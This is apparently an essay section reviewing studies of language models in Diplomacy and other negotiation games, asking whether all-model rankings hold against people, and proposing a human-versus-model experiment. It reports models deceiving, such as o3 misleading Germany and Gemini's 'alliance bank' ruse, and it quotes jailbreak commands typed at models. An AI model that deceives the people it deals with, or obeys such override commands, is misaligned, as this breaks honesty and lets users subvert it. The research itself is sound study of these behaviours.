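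The games also show that a model will sometimes break its word without being trained to. In one clear case, o3 wrote in its diary that it had misled Germany. That case is enough to show that this happens, but not how often, or whether models would do it to people.

The scores have no human reference point. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) raises this problem with Werewolf Arena, whose ratings for the party game Mafia compare models only with one another. The best of twelve models at Diplomacy could likewise be better or worse than an average webDiplomacy player. Duffy and colleagues say future work should include human opponents.

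### People and models at one table

No published study appears to have put people and recent language models in the same game of Diplomacy. When someone on the website Product Hunt asked how the AI Diplomacy models would do against a human, Every's team replied that they would try to launch that next. In an earlier tournament, two people played with five bots, all built before the current models. According to the Texas Advanced Computing Center, that tournament concluded SHADE, an 18-month program run by the US defense research agency DARPA.

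*Cooperate to Compete* does include people, but its game is a simplified version of Risk. Four players fight over twelve territories. Each player has a secret objective, sees only nearby territories, and can make private, non-binding deals. Forty students and faculty members played 82 games. In each game, one person faced three models from a pool of six without knowing which ones.

People won 41.5% of these games, well above the 25% that equal players would average. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with a model in the human's seat. Models assigned at random from the pool won 22.0% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6%. Gemini was therefore about as good as these people at beating models. The replays included no people, so they don't show how good Gemini is at beating people.

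The researchers also rated people and models on one scale, and people rated level with the three strongest models and above the three weakest. These ratings combine games with and without a person, so they don't show whether the models' order changes when a person is playing. The games with people would be weak evidence on their own, because the six models won only 48 of them, about eight each.

A closer test used So Long Sucker, a four-player game from 1950 that John Nash helped design and that nobody can win without betraying someone. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, published on a website named after the game, describes 146 games among four models in January 2026. The site then opened the game to the public, and 605 people each finished a game against three models.

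| Model | Wins in the longest all-model games | Wins in games with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 3.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 20% | 2.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 10% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 9.4% |

Gemini's fall is weaker evidence than it looks for the site's conclusion that AI deception works on other AIs but not on people. People won 88.4% of their games, which left an average of about 3.9% for each of the three models, and Gemini did about that well. The models may also have lost for reasons unrelated to deception. When they captured chips, they used the capture against another model 86% of the time and against the person only 14%, while choosing among their three opponents at random would have targeted the person a third of the time.

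The change in order matters more here, since Qwen3 went from last place to first. But it won only about nine games against people, and its lead over Gemini is less than two standard errors. The two models also played in different lineups, Qwen3 nearly always with Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3, and Gemini usually with Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS.

People mostly attacked whichever models were in the game. The site explains the result by saying that people left Qwen3 alone, since they aimed only 3.9% of their captures at it and 51.1% at Kimi K2. But in the games listed by team, Qwen3 filled about 6% of the models' seats and Kimi K2 about 55%.

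The human win rate may also be biased, because about nine sessions in ten ended early. So Long Sucker reports that only 0.7% of the people who quit partway through had been eliminated, so eliminated players quitting can't explain much of any bias. But players can see that they are losing long before they are eliminated, and some may have quit for that reason.

The all-model games give reason for caution even without the human results. GPT-OSS won 67% of the shortest games but 20% of the longest, while Gemini rose from 9% to 70%. The figures for the longest games could come from as few as ten games, so the exact percentages mean little. Gemini's behavior also depended on its opponents. Against other models, it offered to keep their chips safe in an "alliance bank" and then closed the bank. In 16 games among four copies of Gemini, none mentioned a bank.

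*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found a similar dependence in customer service tests, where one language model plays the customer and another tries to help. GPT-4o's success rate changed by nearly nine percentage points when one version of Claude Sonnet replaced another as the customer. In Diplomacy, researchers have measured large effects of this kind for older programs such as DORA. Such an effect is still conjecture for the twelve models in Duffy and colleagues' ranking, because all of them faced the same six opponents.

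### Opponents who agree too easily

A manipulative model might win all-model games because its opponents accept almost anything. *Cooperate to Compete* offers some evidence for this. People closed a deal in 73.5% of their negotiations, compared with 94.0% for the models that took their seats. People also promised an opponent support about once in every 16 deals, while the models did so more than once in every three. The other side was always a model, so the difference came from whether a person or a model held the seat.

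The researchers then changed the models' instructions. Telling a model to use deception when necessary raised its win rate against other models from 22.2% to 32.7%, and telling it to ask for more in negotiations raised it to 30.9%. People turn down more deals than models do, so they might be harder to exploit, but nobody tested these instructions against them.

Besides trusting too much, models may fail to act on what they learn about whom to trust. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), models represented organizations that negotiated with one another repeatedly, and one model secretly worked against the rest. The others identified it within a few games. But without guidance on how to use that knowledge, they did not get significantly better results than models that kept no record of trust. A person who spots a traitor in Diplomacy would probably at least stop supporting that player's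 attacks.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared groups of models with groups of people in a trading game. The groups achieved similar surpluses, 62% for the models and 59% for the people, but traded very differently. People made offers that seemed fairer, while the models made more conservative ones, which other models accepted more often. Similar results in separate groups therefore don't show what would happen if models and people traded with each other.

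Some models are harder to fool than Duffy and colleagues' persuasion trials suggest. In 12 of the So Long Sucker games, people tried to make the models obey them by typing commands such as "JAILBREAK JAILBREAK JAILBREAK". No model obeyed, although a similar command had often worked on Mistral-Small. An advantage that depends on such tricks could disappear against better models as well as against people.

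### The harness and the judge

There is better evidence that a harness affects rankings. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on two-sided negotiations adapted from business school courses. Each model played with and without a harness that tracked the other side's preferences and planned every round. In negotiations over several issues, the harness moved ERNIE-4.5 from 12th place to 7th and Grok-3-mini from 11th to 8th, while the strongest models gained little.

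In Diplomacy too, the order of the models can evidently change with the prompt, since GPT-5 did badly with one prompt and well with another. How much of Duffy and colleagues' table would change under a different harness is unknown. The table ranks combinations of model and harness, which is not necessarily a flaw, because anyone who entered a model in a game against people would also have to choose a harness.

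Rankings of honesty are also weak because a language model usually decides what counts as a lie. In *Cooperate to Compete*, GPT-5.2 judged whether the player who opened a negotiation had deceived the other, although GPT-5.2 was also one of the players. The judge could read the private reasoning of the model it was judging, which is better evidence than messages alone.

Duffy and colleagues' judges agreed with one another only moderately. Researchers could test the judges' accuracy on the human games that Peskov and colleagues collected, in which senders marked their own lies. Errors by a judge could easily change which model looks most treacherous, though they would not change who won a game.

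### Negotiating like a person

Results among models might carry over better if models negotiated as people do. Li and colleagues measured how close models come, using the eight tactics that the team had linked to success in games between people. They had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, label the messages in 4,000 webDiplomacy games. They had first checked several possible judges against three experts on 128 messages, and the agreement was moderate on average but better than that of the crowd workers who had labeled such messages before.

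People who write more use more of every tactic, so Li and colleagues controlled for how much each player wrote in their regression of the link between tactics and supply-center gains. In the table's last column, a positive number means that more use of the tactic was associated with larger gains.

| Tactic | What the message does | Simple correlation | Coefficient allowing for volume |
|---|---|---|---|
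| Game move | Discusses the two players' moves | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Rapport | Builds trust and understanding | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Sharing information | Passes on news of other players | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Reasoning | Explains or predicts moves | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Apology | Expresses regret | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Compliment | Praises the recipient | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Reassurance | Restores the recipient's confidence | 0.15 | −0.25 |
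| Personal thoughts | Reveals opinions or feelings | 0.13 | −0.05 |

Only discussing moves and building rapport kept a clear positive link to gaining centers. This doesn't mean players should stop reassuring allies, because the tactics tend to appear together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. A player whose position is getting worse may also have more explaining and reassuring to do. Together, the tactics and message lengths predicted with about 61% accuracy whether a player would gain centers, compared with 50% for guessing.

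To compare models with people, the researchers took 1,000 negotiations from these games and had a model write one reply in a player's place. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a version of Llama 8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and the 24-billion-parameter Magistral. Magistral's mix of tactics was closest to that of people, and the R1-trained model's was furthest from it. All three models offered less reassurance and revealed fewer personal thoughts than people did. Further training on 18,420 messages from negotiations that preceded a gain in centers brought the models' overall mix of tactics closer to the human one.

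It is doubtful that this made them better negotiators. Reassurance and personal thoughts, which the models underused, are among the tactics with negative coefficients. After the extra training, the R1 version also promised an ally two impossible moves, an army from Belgium to Moscow and a fleet from Kiel to St. Petersburg. Li and colleagues mention this plan as an example of clearer commitments, which shows how little a measure of style depends on what is possible on the board.

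None of the models played a game, so such a message never had consequences for them. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and leave live play to future work. The models were also small ones from 2024 and 2025, so the gap between them and people is weak evidence of how today's strongest models would compare with people.

### The case that results carry over

Language models will probably do better with unfamiliar partners than DORA did, because they learned from human writing, which covers what apologies are for and how people usually react to a broken promise. They can also exchange messages with an ally to clarify what it meant.

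Models that do well in one social game also tend to do well in others. *SocialGym* (2026) ran 4,588 games among ten models and found a correlation of 0.88 between their rankings in hidden-role games and in social strategy games. If a general social ability explains this, it should help against people as well. The pattern has exceptions, though. In bluffing games, the smallest Gemma 3 model in the tournament came third and a much larger one came last.

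Some of the evidence involves people, since models with higher Diplomacy scores also tend to have higher Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on human preferences. This correlation could reflect general competence more than negotiating skill, but general competence is also useful against human players.

The best support comes from *PieArena*. GPT-5 clearly led the other models at haggling over a price when none of them used the harness. Zhu and colleagues then had it negotiate with business students who had just taken a negotiation course. It did at least as well as the students across 89 sessions about the price of a property and 55 about a job offer. In a separate exercise, pairs of GPT-5s reached 96% of the largest possible joint gain, compared with 87% for pairs of students.

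But GPT-5 was the only model that faced the students, so the study can't show whether the rest of the ranking would hold against people. The negotiations also had only two sides, so a student who got a bad deal from GPT-5 could not join five other people against it.

Large differences between models probably do carry over. A model that forgets its agreements or writes illegal orders will struggle whoever it plays against. There is much less reason to trust the order of models a few points apart, and a ranking based only on games between models does not show that the winner would beat good human players.

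### A bridging experiment

Researchers could settle much of this by ranking the same models in all-model games and in games against people. The simplest test would use two models whose average scores in all-model games differ by about ten points under sum-of-squares scoring. Each would then enter a blitz league, always as the only program in a game with six people. Researchers would keep the model versions, harness, prompts, time limits and end date the same throughout, and assign powers at random.

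| Condition | What the people know | What the model may do |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Some games in the league include a program | Read and send messages |
| Informed | Which power the program is playing | Read and send messages |
| Silent | Same as in the blind games | Read messages but send none |

Everyone would agree to these terms when signing up and learn afterward which games had included a program. The all-model games should use at least two sets of opponents, such as six copies of a small model and a mixture of strong ones. Otherwise, a change in the ranking might be due to those particular opponents rather than to playing against people.

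The informed games are necessary because people play differently against programs. In *Human Trust of AI Agents*, Schneier describes a paid laboratory experiment in which players picked numbers and tried to come closest to a fraction of the group's average. The same people picked lower numbers against language models than against other people, and more of them picked zero, which is the right choice if everyone is perfectly rational. The players in Wongkamjan and colleagues' study also lied to CICERO more often than to one another. If the better model led only in the blind games, its advantage would depend on people mistaking it for a person.

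The silent games would show how much of the lead comes from talking. In *Cooperate to Compete*, models that could not negotiate won 12.3% of their games against other models, while those that could won 22.2%. Running silent versions against both models and people would show whether messages help as much in games with people. A larger experiment should add a version that sends only friendly messages.

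If single-game scores vary as much as they did in Meta's no-press tournament, reliably detecting a ten-point lead in games against people would take about 125 games per model in each condition, or 750 in total. With six people playing each game for two hours, that is 9,000 hours of play. Paying players the $15 an hour that Meta offered would cost about $135,000. Reliably detecting that the lead vanished between the blind and informed games would take twice as many games in those two conditions.

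Putting both models in every game would save money, because each game would produce two scores. But the models might ally with each other or, as in So Long Sucker, fight each other while a person wins.
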